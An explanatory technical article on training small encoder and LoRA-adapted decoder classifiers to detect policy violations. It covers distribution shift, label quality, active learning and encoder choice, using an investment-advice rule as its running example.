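# How well fine-tuned text classifiers detect policy violations in text unlike their training data

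## The task, and the ways new text can differ from training text

A policy classifier is a model that decides whether a text violates a policy, which is a set of written rules. Social platforms run such classifiers on posts and comments. Companies that offer chatbots run them as guard models, which screen the prompts sent to a language model or its responses. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the moderation system they built at OpenAI. They write that a provider wants assurance that its models comply with its own policies, and that some customers, for instance in education, want tighter control over content.

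Developers collect texts, have people or a large language model label each one as a violation or as permitted, and train a model to reproduce the labels. They then apply the model to unlabelled texts, often from another source or a later year, and sometimes after the policy has been rewritten. How much accuracy the model loses depends on what has changed.

The models are usually small because larger ones cost more to run and respond more slowly. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) describe the common arrangement, in which an application sends every prompt and response to a classifier that passes or blocks the pair. A judge model (a large language model prompted to apply the policy) could do the same work, but Sandoval and Topcu consider it practical only offline, not for each item of live traffic. A language model's computation per word grows roughly in line with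 its number of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a judge with 8 billion weights needs something like twenty times as much computation per text as a classifier with 400 million, and the user waits while it runs.

### A rule about investment advice

A policy might forbid personalised investment advice but allow general information. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents a large set of safety-labelled exchanges between people and chatbots, and tests several policies, including a similar one called "Financial Advice". It prohibits recommendations tailored to an individual's financial situation or goals, but permits general information about investing and neutral discussion of financial products.

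A clear violation is "You are 61, you retire in four years and you have £40,000 in cash, so put £30,000 of it into a short-dated bond fund this month." A clearly permitted text is "A bond fund lends its investors' money to governments and companies, and its price usually falls when interest rates rise." A borderline text is "Many people move some of their savings from shares into bonds in the last years before retirement. With four years to go, you may want to look at that."

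Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), draws a similar line for human advisers. Its *Helping firms provide more support to customers making investment decisions* defines a personal recommendation as one that the firm presents as suitable for the person or bases on a consideration of their circumstances. The £30,000 instruction meets this definition, but the description of bond funds does not. Whether the borderline text meets it depends on whether "with four years to go" counts as considering someone's circumstances and whether "you may want to look at that" counts as a recommendation. The FCA lets firms discuss the general merits and drawbacks of an investment decision if they do not imply that it is right for the particular customer. It says a fairly worded disclaimer may help, so adding one sentence to the end of a text can change its label.

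Even the sample violations that Ghosh and colleagues supply do not always clearly fit the policy's wording. One reads, "just put everything in tech stocks and you'll be set for life". It addresses the reader as "you" but contains nothing about that person's finances, so an annotator (someone who assigns labels) who applied only the clause on tailoring could label it as compliant.

### Concrete rules and value rules

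The advice policy is a concrete rule because it specifies things a reader can look for in the text, such as a recommendation and a reference to someone's circumstances. A value rule, such as "respect the user's autonomy", states a good that the text should serve but doesn't specify which texts serve it. Two careful annotators could therefore disagree about the £30,000 instruction without either having misread the rule. One could judge that it violates autonomy because it tells a person what to do with their savings, and the other that it respects autonomy because the person asked for exactly that.

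There is decent evidence that value rules produce this kind of disagreement. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) rephrased 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude as rules, then asked five judge models whether real chatbot responses complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%. They explain the disagreement by noting that such rules have several reasonable readings. For example, "minimize harm" may cover only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well. The study is limited as evidence on annotators because the judges were models, not people, and because most of the rules state values, so there was no set of concrete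 rules to compare them with.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how instructions affect agreement among human annotators. They split 60 annotators into three groups and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group used its own judgement, another followed detailed guidelines, and a control group got only a short definition of hate speech. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The group using its own judgement reached 0.20, the group with detailed guidelines 0.78, and the control group 0.15. The short definition did not improve agreement, and annotators who had it seem to have fallen back on their own views. A rule that states only a value leaves annotators in much the same position as the control group.

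The distinction is therefore one of degree. Enough definitions and worked cases will turn a value rule into something close to a concrete one. Markov and colleagues report working this way, holding regular sessions on ambiguous cases and rewriting their labelling instructions after each. More detail does not help with conflicts between values, though. When a user writes "just tell me what to buy", autonomy conflicts with protection from loss, and a longer definition of autonomy will not settle which should take priority. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports tests of twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. The researchers found contradictions between principles in the developers' written specifications, as well as passages open to more than one reading.

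Even a concrete rule needs labels from people who can see the rule, not just a checklist of facts such as whether the text mentions the reader's age or names a product. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches using rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Some participants said only whether certain features were present, and the researchers then applied the rule mechanically. Others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The checklist method labelled more items as violations in all four settings, by less than 8 percentage points for comments and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. Models trained on the checklist labels also found more violations than human judges did.

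### Models and data splits

The two usual candidates, encoders and decoders, are both transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models. An encoder processes each word using the words before and after it, and outputs a representation of the text (a long list of numbers) instead of new text. A decoder works from left to right and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), as chat models do. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on unlabelled text, in which an encoder typically learns to fill in hidden words and a decoder learns to continue a passage. Fine-tuning is further training for one task on a much smaller set of examples, which here are labelled texts.

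Available encoders and decoders also tend to differ in size and training data, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, avoided this problem by using an encoder and a decoder with 400 million weights each. The two models share their pretraining text, token vocabulary and number of layers, and differ only in reading direction and pretraining task.

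Developers divide labelled data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set, which is held out from training, to choose settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the threshold (the score above which a text counts as a violation). The test set should be used only for the final score. Alderete and colleagues trained on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0 and used the validation set only to choose learning rates. They found that 219 of the 1,964 prompts in the published test set also appeared in the training set, 34 of them with a different label there. A model could get many of those 219 right from memory, so they removed the overlap. They also dropped unusable rows, which left 1,709 prompts.

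A test set made this way is in-distribution, meaning its texts come from the same source as the training data and are labeled under the same rules. Text is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from the training data in source, style, period, share of violations or policy.

### Three things that can change

Write x for a text and y for its label, with y = 1 for a violation and y = 0 for a permitted text. The data under a given policy then form a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting text x with label y. It factors in two ways:

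P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is the probability that text x occurs. P(y | x) is the probability that an annotator following the policy gives text x the label y. For the violation label, y = 1, this probability is near 1 for the £30,000 instruction, near 0 for the description of bond funds, and perhaps 0.5 for the borderline text. P(y = 1) is the prevalence, the share of texts that are violations. P(x | y) is the distribution of texts within each class, violations or permitted texts.

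**The texts change.** The distribution of texts, P(x), changes while the probability of each label given a text, P(y | x), stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and much other work call this covariate shift. Suppose a classifier was trained on letters from financial advisers and now screens a chatbot. "Mate, with a pension pot like yours I'd go all in on gold" breaks the same rule as before, but it looks like nothing in the letters. Markov and colleagues met this problem at OpenAI. Public datasets held mostly short texts from places like Wikipedia and Twitter, while users' prompts were usually much longer, and models trained on the public data did poorly on them. Texts also change over time. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), which deals with the moderation of online comments, treats new vocabulary and new targets of abuse as more likely than a change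 in what moderators consider abusive. A classifier may do poorly on new texts because it has learned cues that merely accompanied violations in the old ones, such as the phrasing of a formal letter. In principle, one that had learned the rule itself would be unaffected, since the rule still gives the correct label.

**The prevalence changes.** P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same, so violations look the same but become rarer or more common. This happens almost by default, because developers seek out violations for training and live traffic contains few. Ghosh and colleagues report that 15,012 (52%) of the 29,048 examples people labelled for Aegis 2.0 were unsafe. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of a sample of real user prompts. The gap is very large, though the two figures cover different categories.

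Suppose the phrase "you should buy" is nine times as common in violations as in permitted texts. If half of all texts are violations, a text with that phrase has a 90% probability of being a violation. If one text in a hundred is a violation, the odds fall to 9 × 1/99, and the probability is about 8%. A threshold that suited the training data will then flag a lot of permitted text, even though the rule is the same and violations look the same.

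**The rule changes.** P(y | x) changes even if the incoming texts stay the same. Most authors call this concept shift, but *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) calls it label shift, a term others use only for a change in prevalence. The running example changed in this way in 2026. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) created targeted support, which from 6 April 2026 lets firms with the right permission make suggestions designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. If a bank's chatbot policy used to forbid such suggestions and now allows them, "People within five years of retirement who hold most of their savings in cash could consider a bond fund" changes from a violation to permitted text.

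A change like this can make the better classifier the worse one. Suppose the bank tests two classifiers on 1,000 texts: 100 recommendations to individuals, 100 suggestions to groups and 800 pieces of general information. Under the old rule, classifier A labels every group suggestion correctly, while classifier B misses 80 of them. Each makes 20 mistakes on the other 900 texts.

| | Mistakes under the old rule | Mistakes under the new rule |
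|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 20 | 120 |
| Classifier B | 100 | 40 |

Classifier A falls from 98% correct to 88%, while B rises from 90% to 96%. In general, let d be the fraction of all texts whose label the rewrite reverses. Let e₁ be the fraction of all texts that have a reversed label and that the classifier used to get wrong, and e₂ the fraction that have an unchanged label and that it gets wrong. Among texts with reversed labels, old mistakes become correct answers and old correct answers become mistakes, so the error rate goes from e₁ + e₂ to (d − e₁) + e₂. A classifier that applied the old rule perfectly ends up with an error rate of d.

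That share can be substantial. Annotators of Aegis 2.0 could mark an ambiguous example "Needs Caution", and this was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 examples. Ghosh and colleagues counted these as safe when training their own models, but a more cautious company could count them as unsafe. A classifier that reproduced the permissive labels perfectly would then be wrong on 13% of the examples under that company's policy.

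*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learning system. It is hard because nothing in the old texts or labels indicates what the new rule will be, though models that take the policy as part of their input are a partial exception. A company can cause concept shift without a regulator by revising its own policy. The changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries since February 2021, some of which only change wording. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, an earlier version barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. The current version bars building or offering AI tools that give such advice to others, with the same exception. It is often impossible to tell from the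 text whether a professional was involved, which is another reason to treat the label as a probability given x rather than a fixed property of x.

Moving a classifier from one organisation to another can have the same effect. The taxonomy in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) covers forecasts of a financial instrument's price, such as "bond prices will probably rise next year". The running policy would allow that sentence as general information.

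A rule can be applied differently even when its wording stays the same. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judge models apply 57 rules to 500 conversations, first one rule at a time and then all together. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts, and the verdicts were nearly always more lenient when the judge applied all the rules together. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and to try it for a few weeks. The judge found a violation when it applied only the rule against regulated advice, but not when it applied all 57 rules. A developer who labels training data one rule at a time and test data with the whole policy is, in effect, using a different version of the rule for each dataset.

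In practice, these changes tend to happen together. Once the bank permits group suggestions, its chatbot will presumably make more of them, so P(x) changes too. The new rule alone also halves the prevalence in the table above, from 20% to 10%. A fall in the overall score does not show which change caused it. To isolate a change in the rule, one can relabel a sample of the old texts under the current policy, keeping the annotators and instructions the same as far as possible. If many labels flip, the rule has changed, and better training on the old labels will not fix the classifier.

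## How a small encoder is trained to apply a policy

An encoder that applies the investment-advice policy has two parts. A pretrained network turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small new layer, the classification head, turns that list into a score for each label. Training adjusts both parts to make the scores match the labels. This is called full fine-tuning because it changes every pretrained weight. Developers who adapt a decoder often freeze the pretrained weights and train small added matrices instead.

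### From text to decision

One example input is the instruction telling the 61-year-old to put £30,000 into a bond fund. A tokeniser first splits this text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin et al., 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder with a vocabulary of 50,368 tokens. Its smaller version has 149 million weights and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

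The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 22 of them in the smaller ModernBERT. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. From each token i the model computes three further vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Token i gives token j the weight

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of a key, and then takes in the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. In an encoder, j can lie on either side of i. The vector for "61" can therefore draw on "put £30,000", which comes later, and can come to represent an age on which someone is basing a recommendation. In a decoder, j never goes past i, so only the tokens near the end have access to the whole text.

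After the last layer, the model pools the token vectors into a single vector h by averaging them or by taking the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. The simplest head multiplies h by a matrix and adds a constant for each label: z = Wh + b. If h has 768 numbers and there are two labels, the head adds 1,538 new weights.

The two outputs in z are called logits. Suppose they are 0.4 for "permitted" and 1.9 for "violation". The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

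P(violation) = e^1.9 / (e^0.4 + e^1.9) = 6.69 / (1.49 + 6.69) = 0.82

The classifier flags the text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. A developer can change the threshold after training because it is not one of the model's weights.

### The loss

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives "violation" a probability of 0.82, the loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.20 when the correct label is "violation" and −ln 0.18 = 1.71 when it is "permitted". For each batch of texts, the training program calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), a report on a family of small guard models, gives typical settings of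 32 or 64 texts per batch, three passes through the data, and a learning rate twice as high for the new heads as for the pretrained encoder.

The slope of the loss with respect to the violation logit is P(violation) minus the label, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a permitted text. In the example, the slope is −0.18 if the label is "violation" and 0.82 if it is "permitted", so it is about four and a half times as steep for the label the model didn't expect. This helps correct the model's mistakes, but it also gives annotators' mistakes more influence on training.

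If only 5% of the training texts are violations, a model can reach a fairly low average loss by giving nearly every text a low violation score. Developers often respond by multiplying the loss on violations by a weight w. With w = 19, the two classes count equally in total. The weighting also changes what the score means. If texts like the one at hand are violations with probability p, the score q that minimises the expected loss satisfies

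q / (1 − q) = w · p / (1 − p)

With w = 19, a text that has a 5% chance of being a violation should get a score of 0.5. For a model that fits the data perfectly, the weighting has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05. Real models don't fit perfectly, so the weighting also affects which mistakes training reduces most.

### Several rules, and long texts

A policy usually has several rules, and one text can break more than one of them. Developers therefore give each rule its own head, which outputs a separate yes-or-no probability, and train on the sum of the heads' losses. A single softmax over the rules would be a mistake because its probabilities must sum to one, so a higher probability for one rule would mean lower probabilities for the rest. The heads share one encoder, which does most of the computation and runs only once per text. Markov and colleagues used eight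 heads for OpenAI's moderation model, each a small two-layer network. They found that this caused less interference between categories than a single deeper head with eight outputs, and needed fewer weights.

Every encoder also has a maximum input length, and software usually cuts off any text beyond it. The limit for older models is typically 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words, while ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens. Minko and colleagues trained on inputs of at most 384 tokens.

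Suppose a chatbot explains bond funds for 600 words and then ends with the £30,000 instruction. If truncation removes the instruction, only a permitted explanation is left, and the classifier misses the violation. If this happens during training, the explanation is still labelled "violation", and the model learns to over-flag general information. Truncation can also remove a disclaimer in the last sentence. Splitting the text into windows and flagging the whole text if any window scores high helps with some rules. It can fail for this rule, which depends on both a person's circumstances and a recommendation, because the two may fall in different windows.

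Public benchmarks probably understate the problem with short input limits. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found that a ModernBERT classifier needed only 512 tokens to match a larger guard model, and explained that most benchmark texts are short or have the decisive content early. Raising the limit also only partly solves the problem, because only every third layer in ModernBERT lets all tokens attend to each other. The other layers limit attention to a sliding window of 128 tokens, so distant parts of a text have fewer chances to interact.

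### Where the labels come from

The loss treats every label as correct, so the classifier learns whatever process produced the labels. Paid annotators with detailed instructions are the most direct source, but they make mistakes too. For each category, Markov and colleagues had internal auditors check ten texts that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the model had scored above 50%. They didn't measure agreement on random texts, because almost all of those are permitted and agreement would be high even if annotators were bad at spotting violations. They also split the training set in two, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the other half. They flagged the texts where a model's prediction contradicted the label. If more than 30% of an audited sample of these texts were mislabelled, they had all the flagged texts labelled again.

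User reports are cheaper, but people also report posts that they merely dislike. A platform's own moderation decisions should be more reliable. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers checked such decisions on the social network Bluesky by labelling posts by hand under Bluesky's own categories. They judged 83.7% of the moderated posts to be unsafe, along with 2.7% of a random sample. At those rates, a developer who labelled 10,000 moderated posts as violations and 10,000 random posts as permitted would mislabel about 1,630 of the moderated posts and 270 of the random ones.

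Judge models are the third source of labels. For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues had people label whole exchanges, but labelled the individual chatbot responses by a majority vote of three language models. The vote removes mistakes that only one model makes, but not an interpretation of the rule that all three share. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) shows how far a model's labels can differ from people's. In that study, Claude Haiku labelled 1,251,487 comments posted under news articles and flagged 22.3% of them as toxic. It caught 65% of the comments that people had labelled toxic and flagged 19% of the rest. Those rates imply that only about 8% of the comments were toxic by the human labels, and that nearly four in five of the flagged comments were not. The model may have applied a stricter standard of toxicity rather than a worse one, but a classifier trained on its labels would learn that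 standard either way.

Wrong labels do less damage when they are random than when they follow a pattern. If each label is flipped at random with probability η, a text that deserves the label "violation" with probability p gets it with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. At η = 0.3, a clear violation is labeled "violation" 70% of the time and a clearly permitted text 30% of the time. The classifier's scores for the two move closer together, but with enough data a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. This is consistent with Na's experiment, in which randomly corrupting 30% of the training labels lowered F1 (a score that combines missed violations and false alarms) only from 83.0 to 80.6.

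Patterned errors don't cancel out this way. *Protect* (2025) reports that audits of public safety datasets found that many labels came from keyword tagging, not from reading the text in context. If a keyword search for "you should buy" had produced the labels for the advice policy, the encoder would best lower its loss by imitating the search.

Some developers use judge models to clean existing labels instead. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled examples from nine safety datasets. It accepted a label only when three models gave the same verdict and category, which settled 20,133 examples, and sent the rest to human experts. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) discards examples on which the judges confidently contradict the label, without sending them to human reviewers. This removes real mistakes, but it also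 removes violations that the judges miss, which probably include the borderline and disguised ones from which a classifier would learn the most. Sending disputed examples to people costs more but seems clearly better.

### Choosing which texts to label

Labelling random traffic wastes most of the money when violations are rare. Markov and colleagues addressed this with active learning, using the current model to help select the next texts for annotators. They scored a large random sample of users' prompts and drew texts from it in three ways: at random, from those with high violation scores, and from those with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. Their model was a small decoder with its output layer replaced, but the method works the same way for an encoder.

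A test of active learning started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, each adding about 2,000 texts chosen from 500,000. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random, and 1.85% contained self-harm content, compared with 0.09%. The resulting models were better in every category. But active learning widens the gap between how common violations are in the training data and in live traffic, so a developer has to set the threshold on a sample that active learning has not selected. It also finds new kinds of violation only if the current model gives them a middling or high score, or if they turn up in the random portion.

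Their second technique, domain-adversarial training, used production texts that nobody had labelled. They added another head, the critic, which learned to tell from the pooled vector whether a text came from the public datasets or from production. The rest of the model learned to classify violations while making the critic's job harder:

min over encoder and classifier of { L_c + λ · max over critic of L_d }

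Here L_c is the ordinary classification loss, L_d is the gap between the critic's average scores for the two sources, and λ, set to 0.01, controls the balance between the two terms. If the critic cannot tell the sources apart, the classifier should be less able to rely on cues that exist in only one of them.

The critic helped most when the model had little other training data, and labels from the target traffic helped far more than the critic did. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when violations get higher scores than permitted texts. For self-harm, a model trained on public data alone reached 0.063 on production traffic, and adding the critic raised this to 0.281. Adding synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production texts raised it to 0.621 without the critic and 0.632 with it. For hateful content, that larger training set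 gave 0.843 without the critic and 0.818 with it.

Judge models now do some of the labelling that Markov and colleagues gave to people. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that keeps the cycle of collecting and checking real cases but trains no classifier. Twenty senior moderators label a first library of cases, and the system classifies each new text by a vote among similar stored cases. The library grows with real cases from the moderation logs, and moderators audit samples of them. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases.

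### The encoders now in use

ModernBERT learned to fill in hidden words from 2 trillion tokens of text, with 30% of the words hidden. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) introduced an encoder trained with replaced-token detection instead. A small generator replaces some words with plausible alternatives, perhaps "bond fund" with "share fund", and the encoder learns to predict whether each token is original. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) argue that this suits classification because the replacements are often close in meaning to the originals, so the encoder must use context to tell near-synonyms apart. The encoder also gets a training signal from every token, while filling in hidden words provides one only from the hidden tokens.

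Encoders are usually compared on GLUE, a collection of sentence-understanding tests. Warner and colleagues report 91.4 for the large DeBERTaV3 and 90.4 for the large ModernBERT, which processed 512-token texts about twice as fast. Those two models had different training data, but *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) compares the two designs after training on the same French text. The DeBERTaV3 design scored better overall and learned more from a given amount of data, while ModernBERT's main advantage was speed. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) presents a newer encoder that scores 91.0 on GLUE and accepts about 32,000 tokens. The top GLUE score for encoders of this size has therefore hardly changed in five years, though the models have become faster and can read much longer texts. GLUE contains no moderation task, so a one-point difference is a poor reason to choose one of these models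 for a policy.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on whether to use an encoder at all. They trained Ettin, six pairs of models, each with one encoder and one decoder, using an open-data version of ModernBERT's recipe. The two models in each pair differ only in reading direction and pretraining task, as in the pair that Alderete and colleagues compared. The classification test was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

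| Weights | Encoder accuracy (%) | Decoder accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 |

The encoder scores higher than the decoder at every size, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. The encoder with 150 million weights also beats the decoder with 400 million. Weller and colleagues then tried to turn the decoders into encoders by training them on the hidden-word task for another 50 billion tokens. This didn't close the gap, and the 400-million decoder's score fell from 88.2 to 87.6.

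This is strong evidence that two-way pretraining helps with classification when everything else is equal. That condition rarely holds in practice, because the decoders that developers adapt are often many times larger than any available encoder. The result also comes from one classification dataset whose test sentences are much like its training sentences, so it provides little evidence about moderation or unfamiliar text.

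### Encoders that take category names as input

An ordinary classification head has a fixed list of labels, so adding a rule means retraining. Some encoders avoid this by taking category names as input along with the text. The developer supplies names such as "investment advice" and "general information", and the model scores how well each one fits the text.

Minko and colleagues built three guard models of this kind. The first has 147 million weights and encodes the text and category names together, so attention runs between them. The second has 145 million weights and encodes them separately, then compares the resulting vectors, so an application can compute the name vectors once and reuse them. The third, Omni, has 209 million weights and starts from GLiNER2, a general-purpose model that already accepted arbitrary category names. The researchers trained all three on the same 467,273 examples,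 mostly about safety and personal data.

On safety benchmarks, the two compact models averaged F1 scores of 73.8 and 74.3, and Omni averaged 76.9. Minko and colleagues then tested all three on Banking77, in which a model identifies what a bank customer wants. None had been trained on it.

| Model | Average F1 on safety benchmarks (%) | Accuracy on Banking77 |
|---|---|---|
| Compact, text and names together | 73.8 | 0.08 |
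| Compact, text and names separate | 74.3 | 0.01 |
| Omni | 76.9 | 0.59 |
| GLiNER2 | 66.6 | 0.70 |

With 77 possible intents, random guessing would score about 0.01. The compact models accept any category name a developer enters, but outside their training domain they can barely use those names to classify text.

Comparing GLiNER2 with Omni, which began with broad training, is a fair way to measure what a model loses by specialising in safety. Safety training lowered Omni's accuracy on banking intents by 11 points, a moderate loss, and raised its F1 on safety by about 10 points. The fall from 0.70 to 0.08 between GLiNER2 and the compact models does not measure this loss, because the compact models started from a different pretrained encoder. They learned to match names to texts only from the safety data, so they never had the broader ability. Omni's broad initial training did not make its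 safety scores worse, and it outscored the compact models on safety, although its larger size and different encoder may account for some of that lead.

This is a reason for a company that expects to add rules to start from a broadly trained model and to test every new category name on labelled examples before relying on it. Banking intents differ greatly from content rules, so the compact models might do better on a new rule that resembles the old ones. Even then, a name like "investment advice" leaves out the exception for general information, and most of the difficult cases under that policy involve that exception.

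## How a decoder is adapted by training a small set of weights

Alderete and colleagues report that the widely used open guard models are decoders with 2 to 27 billion weights. Full fine-tuning at that size takes a lot of memory because the usual training method stores several extra numbers for every weight it changes. It also produces a complete new copy of the model for each policy.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices, which reduces both the memory needed for training and the storage needed for each task. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried the method on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Training needed 350 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,200, and in one set-up the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA does not reduce the computation needed to run the finished classifier, since every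 text still passes through all of the decoder's weights.

### The low-rank update

Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices. A matrix W with d rows and k columns takes in a vector x of k numbers and gives out a vector h = Wx of d numbers. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW has as many entries as W itself. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a new task requires is much simpler than that, and restricted ΔW to the product of two thin matrices:

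h = Wx + sBAx

A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and s is a fixed number. The rank, r, is small, often 8, 16 or 32. A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns them into a vector of length d, which the layer adds to its usual output. At rank 1, A measures how strongly one pattern is present in x, and B adds one direction to the output in proportion to that strength. Under the advice policy, a useful pattern might be a recommendation that refers to the reader's age, though trained adapters rarely learn patterns this clear.

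Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. Write g for the slope of the loss with respect to h. The slopes for the two matrices are

∂L/∂B = s · g(Ax)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = s · (Bᵀg)xᵀ

At the first step B is zero, so the gradient for A is also zero and only B changes. From the second step on, both matrices can change. If A also started at zero, neither would ever change.

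The scale s sets how strongly the added matrices affect the output. Hu and colleagues used s = α/r, where the developer chooses α. Alderete and colleagues used α/√r instead, citing later work which found that α/r shrinks the slopes as the rank grows, so extra rank brings no benefit. With α = 64 and r = 16, the first formula gives a scale of 4 and the second gives 16. Training can therefore differ considerably between two papers that report the same α and rank.

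Since BA has the same shape as W, a developer can add sBA to W after training, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. However, merging makes it awkward to process texts for different policies in the same batch. A developer can instead keep the added matrices separate and swap them, so a company with ten policies could store one decoder and ten small files. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes this way, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

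### Which matrices, and how many weights

A pair of thin matrices has r(d + k) weights, while W has dk. The decoder that Alderete and colleagues adapted has 28 layers and represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers. Each layer has four square attention matrices, which produce the queries, keys, values and attention output. At rank 16, the pair added to each matrix has 16 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 32,768 weights, compared with 1,048,576 in the original matrix.

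Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately after the attention step. Weller and colleagues, who trained the model, give the MLP a width of 2,624. The matrix leading into it has 5,248 outputs, twice that width, because the MLP is gated, meaning it multiplies one set of 2,624 numbers by another.

| Matrices in each layer | Size | Frozen weights | Added weights at rank 16 |
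|---|---|---|---|
| Four attention matrices | 1,024 × 1,024 each | 4,194,304 | 131,072 |
| Into the MLP | 5,248 × 1,024 | 5,373,952 | 100,352 |
| Out of the MLP | 1,024 × 2,624 | 2,686,976 | 58,368 |
| Total for one layer | | 12,255,232 | 289,792 |
| Total for 28 layers | | 343,146,496 | 8,114,176 |

The total of 8,114,176 matches the number Alderete and colleagues report. This is about 2% of the model's 396 million weights. Most of the other weights make up the vectors for the 50,368 tokens in the vocabulary.

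Developers can adapt fewer matrices. Hu and colleagues usually adapted only those for queries and values, which would add 1,835,008 weights to this model. They also tested how best to distribute a fixed number of added weights in GPT-3, using a task in which the model translates questions into database queries. Spreading the weights over more matrices worked better than giving one kind of matrix a higher rank. Accuracy was 73.7% when they adapted the query and value matrices at rank 4, and 70.4% when they adapted the query matrices alone at rank 8. Alderete and colleagues cite a similar, later finding on a model with 7 billion weights, where adapters on queries and values alone performed worse than full fine-tuning and adapters on every matrix matched it.

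The rank mattered little in the same database task. With queries and values adapted, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Hu and colleagues did not expect a low rank to be enough for every task, and gave the example of adapting a model to a language it had not been trained on. Teaching a model more code or mathematics also seems to need a higher rank. Sorting texts into violations and permitted texts probably requires a smaller change than either, since the decoder can already process the text and training only has to strengthen a distinction. Alderete and colleagues found that rank 16 matched full fine-tuning on their 400-million-parameter encoder once they had tuned the learning rates for both methods.

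### The learning rate

Tuning the learning rate matters more for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues began with a LoRA rate of 0.0002, which earlier work had recommended, then tried rates from one-eighth to five times that value. They scored each rate on the validation set by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of permitted texts passed. Between one-eighth and one-half of the recommended rate, LoRA scored 86.3% to 86.9%. It scored 83.6% at the recommended rate and 68.0% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning, whose recommended rate was ten times lower, still scored 83.2% at five times its recommended rate.

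The algebra suggests one reason. If a training step changes B by ΔB and A by ΔA, the layer's effective weights change by

s(ΔB·A + B·ΔA + ΔB·ΔA)

The scale multiplies the whole change, and the last term grows with the square of the learning rate. Hu and colleagues noted that, with the usual optimiser, changing α has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. A learning rate that works at a scale of 2 may be far too high at a scale of 16.

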